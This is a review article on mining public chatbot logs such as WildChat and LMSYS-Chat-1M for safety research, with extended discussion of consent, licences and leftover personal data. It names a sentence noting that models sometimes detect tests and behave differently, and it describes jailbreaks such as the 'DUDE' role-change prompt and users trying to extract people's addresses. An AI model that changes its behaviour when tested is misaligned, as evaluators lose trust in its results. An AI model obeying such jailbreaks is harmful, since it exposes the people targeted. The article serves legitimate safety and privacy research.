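# Mining Public Chatbot Logs for AI Safety Data: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Their Uses

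## What public chatbot logs are and why safety researchers use them

Public chatbot logs are collections of real conversations between people and AI chatbots that researchers have published for others to study. The two best known are WildChat, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. Each holds about a million conversations. Both groups collected them by putting chatbots on a public website, letting anyone use them for free, and recording what people typed and what the models answered. Safety researchers search these logs for harmful requests and for the ways users try to get around a model's refusals, then use what they find to train and test other models.

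### What one record holds

A chatbot log is a stored record of a user's messages and the chatbot's replies, often with the time and a rough location. In an invented example, someone in Ohio asks a free chatbot on a Sunday morning in March 2024 how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The chatbot answers six minutes. The person then asks whether an egg straight from the fridge needs longer, and the chatbot says it needs about a minute more.

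In WildChat this would be one conversation of two turns, where a turn is a user message and the model's reply. Some counts, including WildChat's own figures for toxic content, count the message and the reply separately. Along with the text, the record would include the time, the model's name, the language, the country and state, a few technical details that the browser sends with each request, and a hashed IP address, which is a fixed code that replaces the user's network address. Labels would show whether a program had scored the text as toxic and whether the publishers had removed personal details.

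WildChat's hashed IP addresses let researchers link conversations from the same person. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *WildVis*, built a search tool that shows every conversation stored under a hashed address with one click. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used the hashed addresses to study how 7,955 users formed habits over about 140,000 sessions. LMSYS-Chat-1M can't be used this way because its records include no times or addresses. Each record contains only a conversation number, the model's name, the text, a language label and the output of a moderation program.

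### The main collections

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected the first WildChat release by running two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where people host and try out AI programs. One chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other used GPT-4. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024 the service stored about 2.7 million single turns, which the team joined into conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser details. They set aside 14,743 conversations for a separate test and released 1,039,785, from 204,736 IP addresses. The number of IP addresses is only a rough count of people, since some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in about 76% of conversations, partly because the team ran short of money and switched GPT-4 off from July to October 2023. About 41% of conversations go beyond a single turn,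 and 3.7% go beyond ten.

LMSYS-Chat-1M covers more models than WildChat over a shorter period. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Visitors to the group's website could talk to one model, compare two they chose, or use Chatbot Arena, which sets two anonymous models side by side. The site served 25 models, but Vicuna, an open model the group had built, was the default and took part in about half of all conversations, while GPT-4 appears in 7,304. Vicuna had no safety training, so the typical reply in the dataset comes from a small 2023 model that had not been taught to refuse harmful requests.

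Logs of long-superseded chatbots are still in use because researchers mostly want the prompts, not the replies. As Zheng and colleagues point out, researchers can feed the same prompts to another model and collect fresh answers.

WildChat has also grown. The larger release, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to July 2025. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that the collection began with about 4.8 million conversations and that the public version has about 3.2 million after a filter for toxic content. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) puts the number removed at 1.54 million, roughly a third. The filter is sensible for most purposes, but it removes much of what makes the logs useful to safety researchers.

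The 3.2 million conversations also contain a lot of repetition, so they represent far fewer distinct requests. *User Simulators* first dropped exact duplicates and everything already in the first release, which left 2.1 million conversations. About one million of these were in English, and a filter for repeated phrases cut them to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and ends its analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

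Other collections come from conversations that users made public. Several chatbot companies let users turn a conversation into a web page and share the link, and researchers later collect those pages. ShareGPT, an early collection, came from a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations by searching the Internet Archive for share links from five companies' chatbots. These conversations average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in the public WildChat-4.8M, and they keep things that a plain text log loses, such as source links. The newest collection, *sharetrawl*, extends ShareChat to nine platforms and adds conversations every week. Its maintainers say they built it because public collections lag months behind live use and often leave out harmful output.

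| Collection | Conversations | Dates | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | not given | ChatGPT | users' posts on ShareGPT.com |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | April–August 2023 | 25 models, about half Vicuna | free chatbot website |
| WildChat (first release) | 1,039,785 | April 2023–May 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | free chatbots on Hugging Face |
| WildChat-4.8M (public version) | 3,199,860 | April 2023–July 2025 | GPT models, 90% GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini | same service, continued |
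| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude | public share links |
| sharetrawl | 244,484 | 2022–September 2026 | chatbots on nine platforms | public share links, 31% from ShareChat's list |

Adding the rows together would count some conversations twice, because about 759,000 conversations in WildChat-4.8M also appear in the first release. Researchers do combine the two kinds of source. For example, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses 489,283 exchanges from ShareChat and WildChat-4.8M to study when users question a chatbot's answer.

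### What safety researchers look for

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and some users try to get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer anyway. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a test set drawn from the Vicuna website, quotes one that begins by telling the model to become a different AI called DUDE, which can do anything. The invented character is the jailbreak tactic, and the harmful request comes after it. Another user can keep DUDE and substitute a different request. Researchers who study logs often want to analyze the tactic and the request separately.

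Safety researchers need a program to do the first pass through a million conversations. A moderation classifier scores text for categories such as sexual content, hate or violence. Text that scores above a set threshold is flagged, though it may not be harmful. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes the output of OpenAI's classifier for each message. A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a prompt or reply in a running product is harmful, so that the operator can block it. Both classifiers and guard models learn from examples, and Zheng and colleagues trained their own moderation model on flagged messages from their logs.

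Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. This is called over-refusal. Real logs are useful for addressing this problem too, because they contain many harmless, oddly worded questions that researchers would be unlikely to invent.

To test whether this training works, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. For harmful requests, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. Two widely cited benchmarks of this kind are AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench, with 400. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts to measure over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests.

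### Private logs, public logs and researcher-written prompts

The companies that run chatbots have the best record of how people use them. Yan and colleagues note that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, while the first WildChat release covered 204,736 IP addresses over thirteen months. A company can use its production data, the private record of conversations with its deployed models, to find out how often something goes wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They kept the start of each real conversation, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They published total rates and statistical comparisons, but not the conversations.

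Companies have two reasons to keep chat logs private, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each one matters. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing from inside OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, cite privacy, while Zheng and colleagues, writing from a university, cite competition. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen AI companies on what they disclose and found usage data among the most opaque topics. Even researchers who get access to logs may be unable to share them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be released, then repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M so that others could check it. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers began building their own collections because companies did not disclose in detail how people use their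 products.

Without logs, an outside researcher has to rely on researcher-written prompts. These are test requests composed by a researcher, a model, or a member of a red team, a group assigned to search a system for weaknesses. Red teams can tailor their attacks to the system they are testing, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes, though the results depend heavily on the team's members and instructions. Testing whether a system will help with a biological weapon should not wait until a real user asks, and Williams and colleagues still regard researcher-written tests as crucial for rare and severe harms.

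Safety benchmarks are much less useful for showing what happens in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues write that the prompts cover too narrow a range, that their writers choose them because they are likely to cause failures, and that models sometimes detect the test and behave differently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measured part of the gap by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure based on shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the users' queries. A second measure, which compares meaning, gave almost the same result.

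This finding shows less than it seems to, because the LMSYS sample represents ordinary use, and a benchmark of attacks should differ from requests for help with homework. Kaur acknowledges that the prompts might still resemble what real attackers type, and that settling the question would take a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur believes does not exist. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M do contain real attacks, but they are scattered among other conversations and marked only by an automatic label, so much of the safety work on these logs consists of finding them.

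Researchers also use logs because they are large. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that it gives none across *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, a model has a 59% chance of passing all 520 of AdvBench's prompts. With 100,000 prompts, the chance is practically zero. A researcher can sample that many from WildChat in an afternoon, which is more than any team writes by hand. Logs in which the same template appears thousands of times break the assumption of independence, so the true gain is smaller than the formula gives for the raw number of prompts.

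Public logs are closer to real use than the prompts researchers write, and anyone can repeat a test built on them, but they are older and far smaller than the data companies hold. Sheahan and Carroll, who could compare WildChat with OpenAI's own data, call WildChat a "loose but useful proxy".

Using real conversations also has drawbacks. People agreed to publication by accepting a form or terms of use before they chatted, and how much that agreement covers is open to dispute. Some of their messages contain personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses or account numbers, and automatic removal does not catch all of it. The users are also an unusual sample, since they happened to find a free chatbot on a site for AI developers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* acknowledges a trade-off of this kind and still describes WildChat as "likely the best public dataset that exists".

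## How the conversations were collected and what users agreed to

Everyone whose messages went into WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M was supposed to accept a notice before typing. One notice was clearer than the other that the conversations would become public. Users were not paid, and the researchers did not know who they were.

### The two consent procedures

Visitors could use WildChat's chatbot on Hugging Face Spaces without creating an account or giving personal details. On the project's website, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says it offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 "in exchange for consensual chat history collection". Before chatting, visitors had to accept an agreement covering what the service would collect, how the team might use and share it, and how long they would keep it. They then had to accept a second, shorter message, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* quotes: "By clicking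 OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

LMSYS asked visitors for agreement once, when it required them to accept the website's terms of use. Zheng and colleagues treat that acceptance as consent to release the conversations. Visitors did not register, and they neither paid nor were paid. They came for the models and a public leaderboard, which the team updated regularly to keep people interested.

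The practical difference is WildChat's second message, a pop-up that contained little besides a sentence about publication. Most people accept terms of use without reading them, so a clause about releasing data is easy to miss there. Visitors who skipped WildChat's long agreement still had to click past the pop-up.

### What users could understand, refuse and take back

Research ethics normally requires that people understand what they are agreeing to, are free to refuse, and can change their minds, so a click to accept is not enough by itself.

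*AI Fiction in the Wild* doubts that all WildChat users read the agreement or understood what it implied. The phrase "my data" is easy to misunderstand, because it covers the hashed IP addresses that let researchers link a person's conversations. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) also linked conversations across addresses. They found near-identical story prompts under different hashed addresses, thought the simplest explanation was one person using several networks, and merged those addresses into "inferred users". One inferred user had 5,560 separate groups of edited prompts. Someone who clicked OK may have imagined an isolated, anonymous chat on the internet, but probably not a linked record of this size. The team did not try to connect the merged records to real people, and they paraphrased every example they printed.

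LMSYS-Chat-1M had the weaker notice, but its records, which lack times and addresses, also expose less about each person.

How free people were to refuse depends on what they would have lost by refusing. In 2023 the usual way to get GPT-4 was a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month. Avoiding that fee was a modest inducement for most people in rich countries, but it may have been a strong one elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that some users came from lower-income backgrounds or from countries where ChatGPT is banned, and refusing could have left them without any such chatbot. Still, most conversations in WildChat's first release were with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI already offered free to anyone with an account. Many users therefore gained privacy from OpenAI, or convenience, more than a better model. LMSYS visitors mostly talked to Vicuna, and probably few felt pressed to give up their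 privacy for that.

Users can have their conversations removed from WildChat, but copies published elsewhere may remain. Deshmukh and colleagues report that WildChat's creators redact data when users ask and have removed some users entirely. To respect those removals, Deshmukh and colleagues publish only their own labels and the IDs of the conversations they studied. Other researchers must look up the text in the official WildChat release, where a withdrawn user's conversations no longer appear. *AI Fiction in the Wild*, which shares two authors with that paper, announced the release of its subset of fiction conversations and a website for browsing them. Text copied in this way remains available after a user withdraws until someone updates the copy.

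Anonymity makes it harder for users to have their conversations removed. A person with no account has no login to prove that a conversation is theirs, and would have to find it by its text or an old IP address. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they could use only the text. Deleting a conversation from a dataset also doesn't remove its influence on models already trained on it. One such model is WildLlama, a chatbot that Ai2 built using WildChat, which predicts what users will type as well as what the assistant will answer.

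### Whether users could foresee safety research

LMSYS users could have guessed that researchers would study which models people preferred, since the site asked them to compare models, but jailbreak research was harder to foresee. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left unsafe conversations in the release so that others could study them, and made a safety test from 50 jailbreak conversations.

Later uses are even further from what a visitor would have had in mind. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for finance, medicine and law. Several of the team worked at the Korean bank KakaoBank. They took prompts from both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, using labels from OpenAI's moderation program to balance harmful and harmless ones. For selected prompts in their training set, they had an older and more compliant model write the answer that a safer chatbot would refuse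 to give. A user's question from 2023 could therefore end up in a bank-backed moderation system, paired with a harmful answer that the user never received.

How much this matters is debatable. Someone who pasted in a DUDE-style jailbreak loses little more than the jailbreak itself when a guard model learns to recognise it. It is easier to sympathise with someone who wrote about hurting themselves. OpenAI's program flagged 863 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for self-harm. Some are surely fiction, but others may have come from people in distress, who would not expect their messages to become examples of harmful input.

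The usual defence is that nobody can list every future use when collecting data for research. The preamble to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly supports this, since it says that people may consent to certain areas of scientific research when the exact purposes are not yet known. An agreement to research use fairly clearly covers safety research. It covers training a commercial product less clearly, although anyone who knows what an open licence allows could predict that use when the data is published under one.

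### People who never agreed

WildChat's pop-up refers to "my data", but users also type in other people's data, such as when they ask for help with a message to a colleague or describe a sister's illness. The colleague and the sister did not agree to anything, and a better form or stronger consent from the user would not protect them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which studied donated chat histories, notes that donors describe workplaces and other people, and that no automatic method removes such details reliably.

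Public figures appear too, and some conversations about them are hostile. In *sharetrawl*, one of the shared-link collections, an AI model labeled 4,057 conversations as defamation and 2,253 as privacy problems. These counts are rough because a model assigned the labels. The maintainers offer removal to anyone who is "in" a conversation, which would include people the user only named.

Some messages may also have reached WildChat through an intermediary. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports a set of more than 200,000 very similar transcripts, which it calls "Blockman", in WildChat-4.8M. Its best guess is that somebody used the free service to power an online agent. If other people were talking to that agent, their messages entered the dataset without them seeing either notice.

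The other gap concerns children, because a service that asks for no account or personal details can't tell a 14-year-old from an adult. LMSYS did not register its visitors either. *EduWild* (2026) collected 1,744 conversations with chatbots that educators had built, most of them with end users who had no accounts and came in through anonymous links. Those end users had to accept a data policy and confirm that they were at least 18. A teenager could falsely confirm this, but the chatbots were for higher-education courses, which made it likely that users were adults, a check that an open website lacks.

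WildChat's creators removed some material relating to minors before releasing the larger collection. An unofficial copy of the dataset's description lists 4,804,190 conversations collected and 4,743,336 left after the removal of minors, a drop of 60,854. It is unclear from the wording what they removed. OpenAI's moderation program has a category for sexual content involving minors, and a filter on that category would produce such a drop but would not remove a child's ordinary homework conversation.

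### Ethics boards and data protection law

In the United States, universities send research on people to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether studies treat participants properly. Teams working with chatbot logs have handled this in different ways. Yan and colleagues obtained IRB approval before gathering shared links for ShareChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* did not seek approval, because WildChat was already public. Deshmukh and colleagues decided that their study fell outside the federal definition of human-subjects research because they did not interact with the users and, they argue, the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

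That second argument, that users have no reasonable expectation of privacy, depends on whether the pop-up made them understand that strangers would read their messages. *AI Fiction in the Wild* raises doubts that it did. Both teams also justify their work by weighing benefits against risks. Deshmukh and colleagues write that without public logs, outsiders would have only the summary statistics that companies choose to publish and could not verify them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* accepts that some risk to users may remain, but considers the research justified by their explicit consent and by the public's need to know how people use these tools. This is a reasonable case for using existing data, but a weaker one for collecting more in the same way, since a new project could write a better notice.

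European law is stricter, at least as written. The GDPR can apply to an organisation outside the EU if it offers a service, even a free one, to people in the EU, but having a website they can reach is not enough. The law still covers a record after its address has been replaced with a code if someone could use other information to link the record to a person. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give.

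Two of the regulation's provisions bear directly on chatbot logs. A request for consent inside a longer document must stand out clearly from the rest, which favours WildChat's separate message over LMSYS's terms of use. The regulation also casts doubt on consent when a service requires it but does not need the data, and a chatbot can answer a question without publishing it. WildChat's creators could reply that publication was an openly stated condition of free access, and that the project would have had no reason to exist without it.

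A dataset collected with a flawed consent form may still be lawful, because the GDPR allows other grounds for using personal data, including legitimate interests. Researchers may refuse to erase data when erasure would seriously impair their work. They may also be excused from notifying people whose details came from somebody else, such as a colleague or sister mentioned in a chat, if contacting them would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR sets further conditions for data about sensitive subjects such as health and sex life, which often appear in chatbot logs.

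### Licences and gates

Collectors may use the conversations only as users consented, and they release them under a licence that governs everyone else's use. Ai2 first released WildChat under its own ImpACT licence, which restricted its use, and later moved it to the Open Data Commons Attribution licence (ODC-By). *Adopt ≠ Adapt* notes that WildChat-4.8M is also under ODC-By. This licence lets anyone copy, adapt and share the collection, including for profit, as long as they credit the source.

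LMSYS chose tighter terms. *Value Portrait* (2025), a study that used the data, summarises the LMSYS-Chat-1M licence as allowing research and commercial development but forbidding passing the dataset to third parties. Anyone using the dataset must not try to identify people or infer sensitive personal details, and must apply suitable filters and safety measures.

| Collection | Licence | Passing on copies | Access |
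|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | ODC-By | allowed with credit | open |
| WildChat-4.8M, full version | separate release | not covered here | on request |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | its own licence | forbidden | after accepting the licence |
| ShareChat | CC BY-NC 4.0 | non-commercial, with credit | public, for research use |
| *sharetrawl* | CC BY-NC 4.0 plus access terms | forbidden | maintainers approve each request |

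An open licence makes safety research easy to repeat, because a team can publish its test set with the users' prompts included. But it also lets copies of those users' conversations spread beyond anyone's control. A ban on redistribution makes it easier, at least in principle, to withdraw data, but it depends on people obeying it. Choi and colleagues, for example, announced the release of their training data, which draws partly on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Unless they left those prompts out or had permission, the release would conflict with the terms as *Value Portrait* summarises them.

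WildChat-4.8M also has a toxicity filter, which keeps roughly 1.5 million conversations out of the public version unless researchers request access to the full one. The full version holds 4,743,336 conversations, according to both Deshmukh and colleagues and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Deshmukh and colleagues thank Yuntian Deng, one of WildChat's creators, for helping them get the data.

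The gate mainly protects readers from offensive text, but it also gives users some privacy, since the conversations behind it are likely to be the ones that would embarrass them most. However, it misses some explicit prompts. Deshmukh and colleagues ran their own classifier over about 1.7 million English prompts labelled non-toxic and found that 3.3%, or roughly 56,000, were explicit. Users agreed to publication without being promised a gate, so these prompts do not breach the agreement, but they show that users can't rely much on the split for privacy.

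### Conversations from shared links

ShareChat and *sharetrawl* had no consent form, because their collectors gathered pages that users had already made public and had no contact with the users themselves. Yan and colleagues defend this by arguing that users shared the conversations voluntarily. They add that they bypassed no logins, removed personal details, and forbade attempts to identify anyone.

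They also see an advantage over WildChat. Its users agreed to be recorded by researchers before they typed anything, and knowing this may have changed what they wrote. People who share a link decide to do so afterwards, when they already know what the conversation contains.

But people who share a link to a conversation have not thereby agreed to include it in a dataset. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity holds that information should travel according to the norms of the setting where people disclosed it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) applies this idea to chat histories that people donate to research, and the idea fits shared links at least as well. A student who sends a link to a study group expects the group to read the conversation. Keeping a permanent copy in a research archive, sorted by topic and scored for harm, goes beyond that expectation.

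Where a link was found affects how far collecting the conversation departs from what the user intended. A person who posts a conversation on Reddit wants strangers to see it. The links that Yan and colleagues took from the Internet Archive do not show how many people the user meant to reach. *sharetrawl* also draws on code repositories, forums and urlscan.io, a service that keeps records of web addresses submitted for security checks. A link emailed privately to one colleague could end up in those records if the colleague's email software submitted it for a check.

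*sharetrawl* has a more detailed removal procedure than many larger projects. To have a conversation removed, a person posts its share link on the dataset's discussion page, and the maintainers leave it out of the next weekly version. They then erase the earlier versions so that nobody can recover the conversation from the dataset's history. Everyone with access has agreed to delete removed conversations when notified. Before each release, an automatic screen also runs to keep out material that raises child-safety concerns, and it holds back any conversation it fails to check.

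All this helps only people who know they are in the collection. They also have to make the request on a community page, pointing to the conversation they want to hide.

The ShareLM browser extension works more like WildChat, but lets users decide whether to share each conversation, which neither WildChat nor LMSYS offered. According to the terms in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), people who install it agree to contribute their conversations with open chatbots to a public dataset. They can press a button to keep a conversation out, and fill in a contact form to remove one they shared by mistake.

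### Paid data donation

Researchers can also ask people for conversations they have already had. The GDPR gives individuals the right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT lets users export their full history. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. The team explained the risks, obtained explicit consent, and paid $5 for the conversations, with smaller sums for a survey and optional files. They did not collect the file containing names and contact details. The conversations they collected contain about 825,000 turns and date back to December 2022.

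*How People Use ChatGPT* did something similar with workers on the platform Clickworker in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program in the donor's browser removed names and email addresses before any data left the computer, and donors could withdraw. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) recruited on the same platform in the same four countries and analysed 1,057 people's histories. It set the payment above the local hourly minimum wage. A subgroup of 212 people in India also gave their Google and YouTube histories.

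This is much closer to what research ethics means by consent. Donors deal with a named study, learn its purpose and risks, and can review their history before sharing it. Payment can still influence their decision, perhaps more so where wages are low. Donors are also not typical users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used histories from the same four countries, describes its donors as a convenience sample of people willing to share their ChatGPT history for payment.

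Anonymity and the right to withdraw also conflict when users donate their data. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* gave people the right to withdraw at any time, but said that the researchers could not delete a history once they had donated it. The team kept no link between participants and their data, which protected donors' identities but meant the researchers would not know which history to delete.

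The larger drawback is that researchers outside these teams cannot search the donated conversations for jailbreaks or build a test from them. Karnam and colleagues do not share their data with third parties and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. *How People Use ChatGPT* will not release the text even with names removed, because a history covering several years can identify a person through the events it describes, and because its donors agreed to research but not to publication. WildChat's users consented more hastily and with less information, but their consent did cover publication, and safety researchers have relied on that ever since.

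## Personal information that remains in the released conversations

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both tried to remove personal details before releasing the conversations. In WildChat, the better studied of the two, the software missed some ordinary identifiers, such as email addresses inside blocks of code. It also left in many private details that such software doesn't look for, such as descriptions of a divorce or a drug habit, because they contain no names or numbers. WildChat's users face a further risk because its records let a reader group conversations by person.

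### How the publishers cleaned the text

Zhao and colleagues built WildChat's cleaning program around Presidio, Microsoft's toolkit for finding and removing personal details. They added their own rules and used spaCy, a language-processing library, for named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks words as the names of people, places or organisations. The program searched for details such as names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses in ten languages: English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The team counted 68 languages in the dataset, so conversations in the others probably got weaker protection. Lawyers at Ai2 also review each release.

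LMSYS described its cleaning in much less detail. Zheng and colleagues write that they made their "best efforts" to remove conversations containing PII, but they don't describe the method. They also call the published text raw and unprocessed, which suggests that they dropped whole conversations and left the rest unchanged. Two later papers describe redaction instead. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) mentions a flag on each record for PII redaction, and *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the LMSYS team redacted real people's names. The team may have done both. The difference matters to users because a conversation with the name redacted still shows everything the person wrote around it.

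Automatic cleaning works best on details with a fixed format. Email addresses consist of some characters, an @ sign and a domain, so a short rule catches nearly all of them. But the rule misses "jane smith at gmail", and a similar rule for phone numbers can miss one split across two lines. Names have no fixed format, so the program depends on the recognition model, which uses clues such as capital letters and the surrounding sentence. People typing to a chatbot often leave out capitals and punctuation, and they paste in code, tables and fragments of email that look little like ordinary prose.

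Broader rules would catch more personal information, but they would also delete harmless text. Removing every long number would ruin a maths problem, and removing every unusual word would ruin a program. Researchers want the conversations intact, so publishers have a reason to keep the rules fairly narrow and accept some misses.

### How much the cleaning missed

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) measured the personal information that remained in WildChat. The team had ties to the dataset, since Yejin Choi worked on both projects and two of WildChat's creators helped with the data.

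They drew 5,000 English conversations at random, taking only one from each hashed IP address so that heavy users could not dominate. They left out conversations that began with the same 20 characters as another, and those in which the user typed fewer than 20 characters in all. They then ran Microsoft Azure's commercial PII detector, which has more than twenty categories, from people's names to passport numbers. GPT-4 labelled each conversation with the user's task, such as translation or writing a story, and any sensitive topics.

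The team checked GPT-4's labels by reading 20 conversations for each one and discarding labels that were right less than 70% of the time. The task labels averaged 89% accuracy, and the remaining topic labels averaged 87%. These checks measure how often GPT-4 applied a label wrongly, but not how many conversations it should have labelled and missed.

Azure detected PII in over 70% of user queries, even though WildChat's own program had already screened them for PII. The rate was 48% for translation requests and 16% for requests to edit code. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic that does not count as PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

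Mireshghallah and colleagues single out translation and code because few people think of these tasks as personal, though both contain personal information less often than the sample as a whole. People who want a translation may paste in a private letter, and programmers paste in files that contain a colleague's name or email address. None of the text that Azure labelled as international bank account numbers contained any, but most of it was access tokens, which work like passwords for online services, so the team kept the category. They dropped the passport category because nearly all its labels were wrong, though one marked a real passport number.

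The share of users who revealed personal information about themselves or somebody they knew must be lower than 70%, although the study does not estimate it. Most of the detections were names of people and organisations. WildChat contains a lot of fiction, and the detector marks the names of fictional characters, as well as those of presidents, film stars and large companies. Azure also made outright mistakes, such as labelling the programming expression "object.id" as a web address.

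The rarer categories are more concerning. Email addresses, street addresses and IP addresses were among the least frequent detections, but when the team read them, it found that almost all were labelled correctly and many belonged to real people.

The 70% figure is more useful as a test of the cleaning. WildChat's program was supposed to remove names but could not distinguish real ones from invented ones. An invented name left in the text harms nobody, but it shows that the program missed a name, and it could have missed real names for the same reason. Some of the 70% does not reflect a failure of the program, however, because Zhao and colleagues do not list organisations among the details it was meant to remove.

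Fiction can also contain personal information. Someone writing an erotic story may name a character after a colleague or former partner, and neither software nor a stranger reading the story can tell that the name belongs to someone the writer knows. The story may also reveal what the writer finds arousing, which could embarrass them if people they know found out who wrote it.

The 15% figure also needs care because the team used a broad list of sensitive topics. It includes health, job applications and personal relationships, but also homework and television fandoms. Hobbies and habits appeared in 8.7% of conversations, healthcare in 4.1%, and politics or religion in 0.7%. Still, some examples clearly show what a PII detector misses. In one, a user pasted in a work email reporting a price somebody had just agreed to, and Azure detected the first names but not the negotiation. Azure detected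 nothing in another, where a user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

The jailbreak attempts that safety researchers most want from these logs can contain personal details. Mireshghallah and colleagues found names in jailbreak attempts, including many attempts to make the model give out somebody's phone number or home address. Someone who collects these jailbreaks to train a guard model also collects the names of the people they targeted.

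Before publishing, the team told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples they had found. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, which shares an author with *Trust No Bot*, the maintainers then took steps to scrub the information. How much this helped depends on what they did. The 5,000 conversations were about half a percent of the first release, so deleting only the reported examples would have left similar details in the rest of the dataset. Running a better detector over the whole dataset would have removed far more.

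Mireshghallah and colleagues would prefer to keep users from sending some of these details at all. They suggest that a small program on the user's device could spot personal information and warn users before they send it. WildChat's pop-up appeared too early to give such a warning.

### Linking one person's conversations

The studies of individual users described earlier relied on WildChat's hashed IP addresses. Before hashing each address, WildChat's creators looked it up in GeoLite2, a database of approximate locations, and kept the country and state. The records also include the browser's version and accepted languages. These details rarely change because they belong to the device, so they can help link a user's conversations even after the IP address changes.

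Location also helps link conversations to the same user. *AI Fiction in the Wild* merged addresses only if they had sent very similar prompts from the same state, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. The paper acknowledges that this method can merge strangers who copied the same template, but the method also lets a reader follow someone closely. For example, the paper prints one user's revisions of a time-travel romance between 28 June and 7 July, taken from more than 30 similar conversations.

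Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their description of the data that the hashed addresses and browser details could let researchers link conversations from the same user. In their discussion of ethics, they write that hashing and state-level location ensure it is "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user".

These statements can both be true, because linking conversations is different from finding out who wrote them. Nobody could name a user from only a hashed address and the word "Ohio", but the text of the conversations may identify them. Suppose someone in Ohio asks for help with a CV on Monday, and the cleaning program removes their name but leaves the job title and employer. On Wednesday the same person asks about a rare illness, and on Friday they write an explicit story. A colleague who recognises the CV can use the hashed address to find the other two conversations.

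A name that the program missed in one conversation can identify the user in everything else stored under the same hashed address. Calling identification "not feasible" is therefore too strong. That description is fair for people who never typed anything identifying, but *Trust No Bot* found real people's addresses and a passport number in a sample of only 5,000 conversations. Giving only a user's state also protects them less when the state has few people or the text describes an unusual job.

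In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no hashed addresses, someone who recognises the author of one conversation will usually learn only what that conversation contains.

### What a model can guess from filtered text

Deleting every name and number from a conversation would still leave the person's interests, worries and way of writing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* tested how much a language model could infer about people from these. The 1,057 people who donated their ChatGPT histories had also answered a survey, so the researchers could check the model's guesses against their answers.

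The researchers first used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to look for personal information in the 1.24 million donated messages. It found some in 34.5% of them. Work and education accounted for a quarter of these messages, followed by lifestyle and habits (19%) and mood or personality (12%). Only 1.5% were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender. Donors mostly revealed personal information through what they wanted help with, which a filter that looks only for direct statements would miss.

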